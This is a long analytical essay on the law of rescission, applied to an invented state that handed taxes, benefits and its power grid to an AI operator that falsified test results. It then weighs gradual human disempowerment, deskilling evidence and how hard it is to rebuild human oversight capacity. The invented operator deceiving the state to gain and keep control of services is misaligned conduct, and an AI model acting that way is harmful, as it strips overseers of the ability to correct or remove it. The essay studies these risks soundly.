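Accounts and allowances cannot always make rescission possible. In 1900 the contractors Boyd and Forrest agreed to build a branch line in Ayrshire for a lump sum of about £243,000. The railway company let them inspect records of test borings along the route, though it stated in the contract that it did not guarantee them. The company's engineer had altered the records of four of the 65 borings, honestly believing that he was correcting mistakes. The contractors met far more hard rock than they expected. They complained, accepted an extra £10,000, finished the line in 1905 and sued two years later.

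The contractors wanted the court to set the contract aside and award them a reasonable price for the work, which they put at more than £106,000 above what they had already received. A Scottish court agreed, but the House of Lords reversed the decision in *Boyd & Forrest v Glasgow and South-Western Railway Co* (1915), partly because the parties could not be restored to their original positions. The bridges and cuttings had been made, and trains were running on the railway. "Accounts cannot obliterate it," said Lord Shaw. Lord Atkinson added that a court of equity could order payments to accompany the return of property, but not to replace it entirely.

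This is hard to reconcile with Kruger's case, in which money replaced nearly everything, but the contractors' claim had other problems. The judges found no misrepresentation, and held that the contractors had chosen to finish the job after learning what the ground was really like. The contractors also did not intend to return their payment. They wanted a higher price for a completed job, and it is doubtful that this counts as undoing the contract. Lord Atkinson accepted that fraud would have changed matters, since refusing them a reasonable price would then have let the railway company profit from its own wrong.

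In *Government of Zanzibar v British Aerospace* (2000), a state had bought a jet and complained that the manufacturer had misdescribed it. By the time of the case, the state no longer had the aircraft, and the judge held that it had lost the right to rescind. The decision resembles *Clarke v Dickson* because the claimant could not return what it had bought.

The law is uncertain on whether a buyer who has disposed of the goods can return an identical replacement instead. Tamblyn points to a dispute in which a defrauded investor had already resold its shares. The Court of Appeal thought that buying others of the same kind would not be good enough, but the House of Lords questioned that view in *Smith New Court Securities Ltd v Scrimgeour Vickers (Asset Management) Ltd* (1997), since one ordinary share in a company is as good as another. The point would matter little for a unique aircraft,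 but a state that had received standard computing equipment could reasonably argue that it should be allowed to return equivalent machines.

### Money in place of return

The problem is clearest with services, because nobody can hand back work. In 1970 the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan, then young and unknown, signed contracts with his manager's companies without independent advice. He became a star, and most of the money went to the companies. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Ltd* (1985) the Court of Appeal set the contracts aside for undue influence, although both sides had been performing them for years. The companies had to give up their profits, but they could keep a reasonable sum for their work promoting him, including some profit. Without this allowance, O'Sullivan would have received years of skilled management for nothing.

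In *Cheese v Thomas* (1994), the difficulty was the property's fall in value. Mr Cheese, an elderly man, and his great-nephew, Mr Thomas, bought a house for £83,000. Mr Cheese contributed £43,000 in return for the right to live there for life, while Mr Thomas borrowed the other £40,000 and became the legal owner. Mr Thomas then fell behind with the mortgage. The court set the arrangement aside for undue influence, but the house fetched only £55,400, leaving a loss of £27,600.

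If Thomas had been required to return the full £43,000, he would have borne the entire loss. The Court of Appeal instead divided the proceeds in proportion to what each man had put in. Cheese received 43/83 of £55,400, or about £28,700, and so bore roughly £14,300 of the loss, while Thomas bore the remaining £13,300. The judges regarded the purchase as a joint venture and did not think Thomas had behaved dishonestly. They would have had little reason to make Cheese share the loss if Thomas had been a fraudster.

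In *Mahoney v Purnell* (1996), the court went further. A man had sold his shares in a hotel company to his son-in-law for much less than they were worth, and the court found undue influence. By then the company had failed, so returning the shares would have achieved nothing. The judge ordered the son-in-law to pay the shares' value at the time of the sale, less what he had already paid.

In all three cases the court used money to make up for what could not be returned. The cases concerned undue influence, which equity had always remedied. Duress is a common law ground for rescission, and in the Halpern family's dispute a judge had to decide whether the strict rule applied to it. The family had settled a quarrel over a will, and some of them later said that they had agreed to the settlement under duress. *Doing “Practical Justice” for Duress* (2009) explains that documents had been destroyed,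 as the settlement required, and that the other relatives argued that the settlement and its £2.4 million payment were therefore still binding.

In *Halpern and Another v Halpern and others* (2006), the judge agreed that there could be no rescission without counter-restitution, because the point of rescission is to put the parties where they would have been had there been no contract. A year later, in *Halpern and others v Halpern and Another (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the common law had no special rule for duress and that rescission might still be possible. The judges would have found it surprising if a court could identify serious misconduct and then offer the victim nothing. They left the precise remedy open until a trial had established the facts, so the case is better evidence of the direction of the law than of what a victim will receive.

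### When a court may insist on damages

Rescission can also give a claimant far too much. In 1989 a builder paid Cambridgeshire County Council just over £5 million for development land. The property market then collapsed, and the builder discovered an undisclosed sewer that would have cost about £18,000 to deal with. It tried to return the land and recover its money. In *William Sindall Plc v Cambridgeshire County Council* (1993), the Court of Appeal found that the council had made no actionable misrepresentation. It added that it would have refused rescission even if there had been one, because the builder should not have been able to use the sewer to pass its losses from the market crash to the council.

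Under section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a judge can award damages instead of rescission if there was no fraud. The judge must consider the nature of the misrepresentation, the loss it would cause if the contract stood, and the loss rescission would cause the other side.

For years it was unclear whether a claimant who had lost the right to rescind could ask for these damages. The judge in the Zanzibar case held that it could not, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Salt*. *Rescission for Misrepresentation* (2016) welcomes the clarification. But the rule can be harsh. A buyer misled by a careless seller can usually claim damages under another part of the Act. If the seller was honest and careful, the buyer has no such claim, and once the goods have gone he may have no remedy for the misrepresentation.

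Section 2(2) would not help the operator in the invented case, because it falsified its test results. If it had honestly believed them, it would argue that the agreement should continue and that the state should accept damages. The court would have to compare the operator's loss from cancellation with the state's loss from remaining bound. Damages might be enough for a fall in the quality of some benefit decisions. But if the misstatement concerned whether the system could be trusted to run the grid, the case for rescission would be much stronger, because damages would not remove the danger.

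### The accounts of the invented agreement

The invented state has paid 2.0 billion in fees and used services worth 1.5 billion. If it rescinds, the operator must return the fees. The state cannot return five years of tax assessments and electricity management, so it must pay their value instead. The operator therefore owes the state a net refund of 0.5 billion.

The calculation depends on how the court values the services. Tamblyn describes a problem when a victim has paid the market rate under duress. The court orders the payment returned, then makes the victim pay the same amount for the same services, which recreates the bargain it has just set aside. Judges have made an exception for such cases. Tamblyn prefers the principle of subjective devaluation, which lets a recipient accept that something has a market value but object that she would never have chosen to buy it.

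That principle would help the state only a little. Every government has to collect taxes and keep basic services running, so it could hardly claim that the work was worthless to it, though it could argue that it would have done the work more cheaply itself. If its own departments could have done it for 1.3 billion, the state might claim a refund of 0.7 billion.

The state could also claim for losses that the fraud caused. Kruger recovered his legal costs and the tax on the purchase, and the state might similarly claim the cost of recruiting and training new officials. If that came to 0.4 billion, adding it to the original 0.5 billion refund would mean the operator owed 0.9 billion, plus interest.

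If the state has lost the right to rescind because of the year 4 extension, its basic damages for fraud would again be 0.5 billion. So losing that right may leave the state no worse off financially for the services already supplied. It needs rescission mainly to end its obligation to keep using the operator and to withdraw the operator's authority.

### Whose position does the rule protect?

By year 5 the state has lost 9,800 of its 10,000 officials. The operator could argue that nobody can undo the agreement because the old position has gone for good. The state has a strong answer, because the bar exists mainly to protect the party against whom rescission is sought, here the operator. The officials belonged to the state's side of the transaction, so if the state is willing to take back its authority without them, the operator has suffered no injustice.

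Lord Cranworth's statement of the rule in *The Western Bank of Scotland v Addie* (1867) supports this. He said that a claimant seeking rescission must be able to put "those against whom it is asked" back in their original situation, but he did not say that the claimant must recover everything too. The case results mostly fit his wording.

| Dispute | What could not go back | Who would have received it | Result |
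|---|---|---|---|
| Mining shares, 1858 | The shares in their original form | The sellers | No rescission |
| Ayrshire railway, 1915 | The contractors' work | The claimants | No rescission |
| Fruit shop, 1955 | The lease and the business | The seller | Rescission with deductions |
| Singer's contracts, 1985 | The managers' work | The managers | Rescission with an allowance |
| Hotel shares, 1996 | Shares of any value | The claimant | Payment of their earlier value |
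| Jet, 2000 | The aircraft | The manufacturer | No rescission |

Mr Mahoney's position is the closest to the state's. What he had given up was no longer worth having, and the court treated this as a reason to award him money. It would have been perverse to hold him to an unfair sale because his son-in-law's company had failed. It would be just as perverse to let an operator make its fraud irreversible by persuading a government to dismantle its tax office quickly.

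The railway case is the obvious difficulty. Lord Atkinson refused rescission because the contractors could not take back the work they had done, so he treated the claimant's own loss as an obstacle. Lord Wright likewise described the rule as requiring both parties to be restored, and the first judge in the Halpern dispute reasoned similarly.

Still, the railway company needed protection in that case. It had acted honestly, yet it would have had to keep a line that it could not return and pay over £100,000 more than it had agreed. The state, by contrast, offers to pay for the services it used, and the operator would lose only the future income from an agreement that it obtained by lying. So Lord Atkinson's remark should probably not defeat the state's claim, though a court that applied his words literally could decide otherwise.

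The operator has better arguments about its own position. It may have built data centres and hired engineers to perform the agreement, and it can't return to the market it left in year 0. Courts have usually dealt with such costs through allowances, but would be reluctant to be generous to a fraudster. Spending after the extension is harder to deal with, because by then the state knew about the fraud and had asked for more.

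The state's own conduct also matters. Crompton's rule applied to people who had made restoration impossible by their own act, and 3,800 of the officials left after the discovery. But he was concerned with a claimant who had altered the thing he needed to return. The duty Fullagar described is likewise to look after property so that it can go back to the other side. The operator never had any claim to the officials, so neither principle strictly applies to them.

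The state should worry most that a judge may refuse rescission. The High Court in Kruger's case described it as a discretionary remedy, although other authorities disagree. A judge who believed that pensions would stop and power stations would fail might refuse it, however badly the operator had behaved, to protect the population, who aren't parties to the agreement. The loss of the officials would then count against the state after all, though not for reasons of fairness to the operator.

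### Cancelling first and settling up later

Tamblyn's proposal to separate rescission from restoration would avoid much of this argument. Rescission would cancel the contract's past and future obligations. Unjust enrichment law would then govern claims for repayment, and property law would determine who owned anything that had been transferred.

He thinks this would make a vague area of law clearer. "Practical justice" gives a judge little guidance, and people can't plan around a rule if they don't know how a court will apply it. Unjust enrichment has more developed principles. For instance, a defendant who has spent money in good faith has a defence called change of position. The law already works this way when a contract is void for mistake. Under contract law there is no contract, and other rules determine who gets what back.

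The proposal matters most for victims who can't afford to pay for what they received. Tamblyn would release them from the contract, though they might be unable to recover what they had already paid. A defender of the accepted view could object that this lets claimants escape their obligations while keeping goods they had not paid for. But the other side could still bring its own claim for the value of the goods.

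When a claimant has the money to settle, as the invented state does, the two views often produce the same result. Courts willing to put a price on lost property and used services have already removed most of the difficulty. Tamblyn's scheme would help the state mainly by letting it withdraw the operator's authority at once, without first showing that anyone could restore the old position.

His division also helps show what no court can return. The law of unjust enrichment governs the fees. If the state handed over buildings or equipment, it can ask for them back under the law of property. The operator's authority came from the agreement and ends with it. But the 9,800 departed officials took their knowledge with them. It never passed to the operator, so the operator cannot give it back, and neither stage of Tamblyn's scheme covers it. A damages award could pay for new recruits, but they would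 still need years of training.

Suppose the state cancels successfully and its 200 remaining officials take over. If each can handle as much work as before, they can deal with about 2 per cent of what the old departments did. For the other 98 per cent, the state must either leave decisions unmade or go on accepting the system's answers. The decision handover has ended in law but continues in practice, and so does the trust handover while the operator's systems still run the grid.

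Immediate cancellation could make things worse, because it would end the operator's contractual duty to run the grid. In Kruger's case, the judges mentioned the usual stopgap, in which the court appoints someone to manage the business until the dispute is over. That works for a fruit shop because plenty of people can run one, but the operator's own engineers might be the only people who know the grid well enough to run it.

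A court might instead cancel only part of the agreement. In *Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete* (1995), which Tamblyn discusses, a man had guaranteed a company's past and future debts after the creditor told him the guarantee covered only future ones. The High Court of Australia released him from the past debts and held him to the rest. A state might similarly want to take back benefits immediately and leave the grid with the operator for two more years. English courts have refused to divide contracts in this way. The Australian approach may not help the state either. The man in *Vadasz* had been willing to guarantee the future debts, but the state might never have trusted this operator with its grid if it had seen the real test results.

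The remaining option is for the state to cancel the old agreement, recover its 0.5 billion and hire the same operator under a new, temporary agreement while it looks for other suppliers and trains its own staff. This would be an improvement, because ministers would now know about the fraud and could set an end date. But only this operator could keep the system running the next morning, so it could ask for much more than the 0.5 billion it had just repaid.

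## Can human institutions be rebuilt once AI has replaced them?

In the invented case, the state can cancel its agreement in year 5, but only 200 of its 10,000 officials remain to take over taxes, benefits and the electricity grid. Whether the state could govern again depends on what it lost along with its officials and how quickly it can replace those things. The legal test for restoration doesn't settle this, because it mainly protects the operator.

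### What a state loses when an office closes

Legal powers are the easiest thing to get back. If parliament authorised the operator to assess taxes, it can authorise a government department instead, perhaps within a week. Money is fairly easy too, because the invented state could spend the 400 million or so it pays the operator each year on salaries instead. For some years, though, it would have to pay for both, because the operator would need to keep running the services while the recruits learn.

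Records cause more trouble. The state may own all the files and still struggle to use them if the operator's system stores them in its own format or they show what the system decided but not why. An official who takes over a disability claim needs the reasons to review it.

Hiring new staff does not by itself restore an institution's skills. A department might fill thousands of posts within a year, but the new people won't know how to spot a false invoice or restart a power station after a fault. Officials who keep their jobs but spend five years approving a system's answers may also lose the ability to work out those answers themselves.

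The least visible loss is the public's habit of cooperating with institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on most people complying voluntarily. A reopened tax office would need citizens to file their returns, answer its letters and accept its decisions. If they are used to a system that fills in every form for them, or trust it more than they trust new recruits, the office may need more staff than it had before AI replaced it.

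An institution cannot work again until the slowest part of it has recovered. Parliament can restore an office's powers and budget long before anyone there can use them properly.

### Why a state might stop needing its people

More broadly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because governments need them. People influence the state deliberately by voting and protesting, but they also influence it without trying to. The state depends on taxes from their work, its police and soldiers can refuse orders, and its officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. This gives even an autocrat some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we rarely notice this influence because no society has yet had to do without it.

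AI could gradually make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems produced most of the taxable income, a treasury would have less reason to care whether people had useful skills. If they also did the policing and drafted the laws, the government would need less cooperation from anyone. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Each ministry that replaces people saves money or keeps up with a rival country, and the paper argues that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't.

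This would make rebuilding harder in ways that staff numbers don't measure. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will take over, sometimes well before it does. A government might reopen its tax academy and find few applicants. It might also get little help from other institutions. Normally a state can restrain companies, and voters can restrain the state. In the paper's account, companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so the economy, culture and government gradually lose the ability to correct one another.

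These claims all rest on argument rather than measurement. The closest historical parallel in the paper is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore give less attention to its citizens. The parallel is suggestive, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a country's existing institutions also seem to matter.

The paper also notes that labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. This shows how much the economy still depends on people, but also that a century of automation did not reduce their share. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. This is still a prediction, though it may turn out to be right.

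### A threshold nobody has located

Sahoo proposes the reversibility threshold to describe how such a loss could become permanent. Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise would still be physically possible, but it would cost so much for so long that an institution comparing it with the cost of an AI system would sensibly decline to pay. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much the institution has delegated, and which levels of staff it has lost. A state could therefore cross it without losing another official if AI became cheaper.

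Sahoo models the decline with an equation that, for the main set of assumptions, amounts to this:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − A)

Capacity is people's ability to challenge and change the system's recommendations. D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, from 0 to 1. A is 0.09 in years when people don't use their capacity, and 0 otherwise. If an institution delegates everything and its staff never practise, it loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year. A starting capacity of 100 falls to 83 after one year, 69 after two and about 6 after 15. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years on these assumptions, 8 to 12 on the most pessimistic and 40 to 50 on the most optimistic.

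A threshold appears in every version, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall and can't rise. The equation therefore cannot show whether an institution could recover.

The evidence for the rates of decline is also weak. Sahoo claims that mental skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month and cites, among other evidence, a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a check against US budgets, Sahoo reports that spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because the federal budget was already well over $2 trillion in 2007. Budgets also measure money, which is one of the easier things to restore. Sahoo acknowledges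 that the estimates are very uncertain. The threshold is a useful idea, but nobody knows where it lies for a real institution.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard for permanent human disempowerment. Humanity must permanently lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. Temporary delegation and dependence on AI do not meet this standard. Failing to recover by some date does not prove recovery is impossible, so anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route back will stay closed.

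They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. In year 5, the invented state has very little control over its tax system. But it still has 200 skilled officials and thousands of former ones, so its loss isn't permanent in this sense. Even so, it could have crossed Sahoo's threshold if no government would pay for the recovery.

### Doctors working without the AI

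The best direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

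Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 per cent). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

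The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the decline. The two groups contained different patients, and something else may have changed over those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, a factor that could have affected the result considerably. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

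In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Chance could easily explain that difference, although the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

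Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been relying on it more than they realised. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and any skill they lost may have returned. The studies also used different AI systems and different measures of success, so this explanation needs testing. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

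The Norwegian result is mildly encouraging for a government. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so it suggests that people who stay in their jobs and keep practising can manage without the AI again. But neither study shows what happens to someone who stops for five years, or to a department whose experts have left.

### Nine years to replace air traffic controllers

In August 1981 the United States lost most of its qualified air traffic controllers when they went on strike and President Reagan fired those who refused to return, 11,400 of them according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the air traffic control system, had to keep planes flying while it trained replacements. The case shows how fast a well-funded government can rebuild a skilled workforce when it has a strong reason to, although AI played no part in it.

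McLure gave Congress the early figures below in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986), on behalf of its audit office, the GAO. The last figure is from the GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of the number before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,200 | 100% |
| After the dismissals | about 3,400 | 26% |
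| September 1985 | about 8,300 | 63% |
| September 1990 | 10,800 | 82% |

Nine years after the strike, the FAA still had about 2,400 fewer qualified controllers than before. This was partly deliberate, because the FAA thought it had been overstaffed before the strike and planned for a smaller workforce. But most facilities were also missing the FAA's own target of having 75 per cent of controllers fully qualified.

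Finding recruits was easier than turning them into controllers. Before the strike, a recruit needed four to five years to qualify. The government relaxed its promotion rules so that recruits could qualify in about half that time, but many failed. McLure reported that 58 per cent of those hired since the strike had passed the training academy. At the New York Center, which handled some of the country's busiest airspace, managers estimated that 59 per cent of the academy's graduates then dropped out or failed. These rates imply that about 24 of every 100 recruits would qualify there. In four years the centre had replaced 57 of the 243 qualified controllers it had lost.

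The people who could teach the recruits also had to direct the planes. In the New York area, supervisors spent almost 40 per cent of their time handling traffic themselves. By 1987, GAO found that some facilities could not provide enough qualified instructors even with extra overtime. This problem gets worse as fewer experienced people remain.

Still, the system kept running. The FAA cut air traffic by about 20 per cent at first and lifted the last special restrictions in December 1983. In McLure's survey most controllers, supervisors and managers rated the system's safety as adequate or better, although many said they were overworked. By October 1991 the agency was only about 4 per cent short of its overall staffing goal, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991), but the number of experienced staff had recovered more slowly.

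GAO's *While Thousands Applied to Become Air Traffic Controllers, There's Still a Shortage* (2026) reports that the FAA still has too few controllers, despite about 200,000 applicants over several years. The shortage shows that having many willing applicants doesn't guarantee a trained workforce, though it would be unreasonable to blame it on a strike 45 years ago.

### Bringing back the people who left

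As a shortcut, the FAA considered rehiring some of the thousands of trained controllers who were looking for work, but the people who had stayed were hostile to the idea. In a GAO survey, more than 60 per cent of staff and 85 per cent of managers at the largest facilities opposed taking back any of the strikers. In the invented state, the officials left because the government no longer wanted them, so their former colleagues would have less reason to object. But the officials might not want to return to an employer that had let them go.

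US courts faced a similar question in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting federal agencies. In March, Judge Theodore Chuang found in *Does v Musk* that dismantling USAID, the foreign aid agency, had probably violated the Constitution. He ordered Elon Musk's team to restore employees' access to their email and other systems. Ten days later an appeals court suspended the order. In May another judge told the Department of Education to take back nearly 1,400 employees, but in *McMahon v New York* in July, the Supreme Court suspended that order too.

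Neither suspension settled whether the cuts were lawful. While the cases continue, staff have to find other jobs, move house or retire. If the employees won years later, a judge could restore an agency's powers and budget straight away but could not make its former experts come back.

### Four years or sixteen

The invented state can estimate what it lost by delaying. Suppose each official can train two recruits in a four-year course, nobody leaves or fails, and there are no other trainers. The number of trained officials then triples with each course, because the new officials and their trainers can all teach the next one.

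| Invented case | Start | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins in year 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 | | | |
| Training begins in year 5 | 200 | 600 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 16,200 |

If the state had started in year 3, when it discovered the fraud, it would have passed its original 10,000 officials by year 7. Because it starts two years later, in year 5, it doesn't pass that number until year 21, a delay of fourteen years.

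Rebuilding is slow when few officials are left to teach, because each course only triples their number. If 4,000 remain, the state needs 2.5 times as many to get back to 10,000, and one course is enough. If 200 remain, it needs 50 times as many, which takes four courses, since three multiply the number by only 27. Losing the last few thousand officials therefore adds far more time to the rebuilding than losing the first few thousand.

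The FAA's experience suggests these assumptions are optimistic. In the four years after the strike, the number of qualified controllers grew by a factor of about 2.4, even though the FAA had halved the usual training time. At that rate, if the invented state started in year 3, it would have nearly 9,800 officials after four years. If it started in year 5, it would need five rounds of training, or twenty years, and some of the original 200 would have retired by then.

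The state could also recover faster than the table suggests. If it persuaded 1,000 former officials to return in year 5, it would have 1,200 trainers, and two courses would produce 10,800 officials in eight years. It could also reduce the workload, as the FAA did when it cut air traffic. Flat-rate benefits and a simpler tax code might let 5,400 officials do what 10,000 did before, which would shorten the recovery from sixteen years to twelve. Flat-rate benefits would fit people's circumstances less closely, but the state might accept that for a while.

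### Could AI speed up the training?

The table covers only the case where people learn from other people, at the old pace. An AI tutor could explain tax law to thousands of recruits at once, set practice cases, and let engineers practise handling a blackout on a simulated grid. If each official could supervise ten recruits instead of two, the 200 officials would become 2,200 after one course and 24,200 after two. If the courses also took two years instead of four, the state could finish rebuilding in four years. Rebuilding in a single course would require each official to supervise 49 recruits.

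This is a strong reply, and it makes the sixteen-year figure look much less certain, but evidence from medicine gives some reason for caution. Norway's seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with the AI's help, up from 31.9 per cent before. When they worked alone again the rate was 36.3 per cent, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of a lasting gain. However, the system only marked places on a screen, and some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase. A system designed to teach might do much better.

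Recruits who learn benefits law from a tutor supplied by the operator that falsified its test results may also learn the operator's mistakes, and the 200 remaining officials would be too few to check everything it taught. A tutor from an unconnected supplier would be safer, particularly if the recruits also worked through cases that people had decided before year 0, which would be as useful as the tutor.

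Cost is a further difficulty. An AI system that could train thousands of recruits to be competent tax officials could probably do most of their work itself. The treasury would then be comparing an expensive human workforce with a cheap system that could do most of the same job. Sahoo's threshold depends on this comparison, so better AI could make retraining faster but also make governments less willing to pay for it. A government would have to want human officials for some reason other than efficiency, such as being able to dismiss the operator.

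### Is it enough to direct the systems?

The other reply is that the state doesn't need 10,000 officials. Ministers have never assessed tax returns themselves, and nobody thinks they lack authority over the tax office as a result. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar view of humanity as a whole. They hold that to have meaningful influence, people must be able to shape the machinery's important objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements that govern it, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every part.

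This makes the task much smaller. If 10,000 officials once made every decision, 500 working at the same speed could redo 5 per cent of the decisions as an independent check. The invented state, starting with 200 officials, would have 600 after one course, in year 9. They could measure the system's error rate and tell ministers which rules were producing unfair results. For taxes and benefits, that might be enough to effectively end the decision handover.

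But the 600 would need skills that people usually learn by doing the work. The first 200 learned by handling thousands of real cases, and their successors would need the same practice. An office that only read the system's summaries would gradually come to depend on it again. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally decide everything but ask AI systems what law to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law means. Such politicians have only nominal control over the systems.

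Directing also requires the power to overrule. A minister can overrule a department because its staff will normally obey her, and because she can replace them if they don't. Six hundred officials could find a bad benefits rule and order the operator to change it. But if the operator refused, they could not process the payments themselves, and even fewer of them would know how to run the grid. For the grid, the state would need enough engineers to keep essential supplies going, or a second supplier able to take over at short notice. Until it had either, the trust handover would continue.

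Governments that plan to use AI widely will face the same problem. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The proportion of services run by agents doesn't show how easily a government could remove them. It would be fairly easy to remove them from half the services if experienced officials still decided a sample of cases. But a government could find it very hard to remove them from even a tenth if that tenth included the power grid and the engineers had left.

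## What protects outsiders who have relied on the handover?

Even if the invented state had enough trained officials to govern again, it would have to decide what happens to the 400,000 people who hold permits, land titles or pensions that the operator's system granted. Many will have built houses or stopped working because they relied on these. The law of rescission protects some innocent outsiders, though fewer than one might expect. When it does, the wronged party usually loses a particular asset, not the whole right to rescind.

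### The Jaguar and the bad cheque

In January 1960 a man calling himself Norris bought a Jaguar from Mr Caldwell with a £10 deposit and a cheque for £965. The next day the bank refused to pay the cheque. Norris had vanished, so Caldwell could not tell him that the deal was off. He immediately asked the police and the Automobile Association to help find the car. Norris sold it to dealers, and after several more sales Car and Universal Finance bought it in good faith.

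The fraud made Caldwell's sale voidable, so Norris owned the Jaguar and could pass on ownership until Caldwell rescinded. Section 23 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, which repeats a rule from 1893, gives good title to a buyer who buys in good faith, without notice of the defect in the seller's title, before that title is set aside.

The case therefore depended on whether Caldwell had rescinded before the innocent purchase. If he had, Norris no longer had a title to pass on. A party must normally tell the other side that it is rescinding, but Caldwell had told only the police and a motoring organisation. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965) the Court of Appeal held that this was enough, because a fraudster who deliberately disappears is not entitled to be told, and Caldwell had made his decision clear in the only way open to him. He had rescinded in time, and the finance company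 lost the car.

This is hard on the buyer, who could hardly have known what Caldwell had told the police. In *MacLeod v Kerr* (1965), a Scottish court reached the opposite result on similar facts, and the honest garage owner who had bought the car kept it. English judges soon narrowed the effect of *Caldwell* too. In *Newtons of Wembley v Williams* (1965), the seller had rescinded before the resale, but the Court of Appeal still protected the later buyer under a separate statutory rule about people who have bought goods and hold them with the seller's consent. *Caldwell* remains good authority on how to rescind against someone who has vanished, but fewer owners can recover their cars under it than the decision suggests.

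### When outsiders end the right altogether

If Caldwell had acted too late, he would have lost the Jaguar. He could still have cancelled the sale and demanded the car's value from Norris, but the swindler had vanished, so the claim might have been worth little.

In *Oakes v Turquand* (1867), by contrast, the House of Lords held that a defrauded shareholder had entirely lost the right to rescind. Overend, Gurney and Company, a London finance house, had sold shares to the public in 1865 with a prospectus that concealed how badly its old business was doing. The company collapsed the following May. Shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares, and the liquidators demanded more to pay the company's creditors. Oakes replied that he had become a shareholder only because of the fraud.

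The Lords accepted that his purchase was voidable, but he had not rescinded it before the winding-up began. His name was on the public register of members, where anyone dealing with the company could see who would have to contribute if it failed. Once it failed, the creditors had a claim to that contribution, whether or not they had consulted the register. After the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, the Lords went further and refused rescission to a shareholder who had sued after the bank closed but before formal liquidation began.

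Outsiders can defeat the whole right to rescind when their protection depends on the transaction continuing. Overend's creditors needed Oakes to remain bound because rescission would have removed the money they were counting on, whereas Car and Universal Finance only wanted to keep a car.

### A title older than the register

The good-faith purchaser rule depends on the seller having a title to pass on. A Canadian case shows what can happen when an older right to the land has survived. In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the Cowichan Tribes hold Aboriginal title to about 300 hectares in the city of Richmond, including the site of their former village. Aboriginal title is a collective right to land, based on occupation before the Crown asserted sovereignty. The federal government, the city and private owners held registered titles in the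 same area.

*Municipalities' Fee Simple Interests Not Conclusive Evidence of Indefeasible Title* (Krusell, 2025) summarises the ruling for local governments. The judge held that the province had never had the power to extinguish the Cowichan's title, so granting the land to others did not remove it. Registration is ordinarily conclusive proof of an owner's title in British Columbia, but it was not conclusive against the Cowichan.

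Richmond argued that it had bought in good faith, and the province made the same argument on behalf of private owners. According to the law firm Cassels, Richmond and the province also pleaded laches, claiming that the Cowichan had accepted the grants or waited too long without good reason. Krusell reports that both defences failed, citing paragraphs 3150 and 3151 of the judgment. The argument based on statutory time limits also failed. BD&P's *BC Supreme Court's recent Cowichan Decision* explains that such limits do not stop a court from declaring whether the Crown acted constitutionally.

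Young declared the federal and city titles defective and invalid. She suspended this declaration for 18 months so that the parties could make arrangements (Wikipedia, *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*). She did not invalidate the private titles, and the Cowichan had not asked her to, according to a joint statement quoted in Castanet's *B.C. and Cowichan chiefs start negotiations after landmark court ruling on title*. The Cowichan and the private owners may both have valid interests in the private land, according to the law firm BLG (2025), and the Crown must negotiate in good faith over how to reconcile them.

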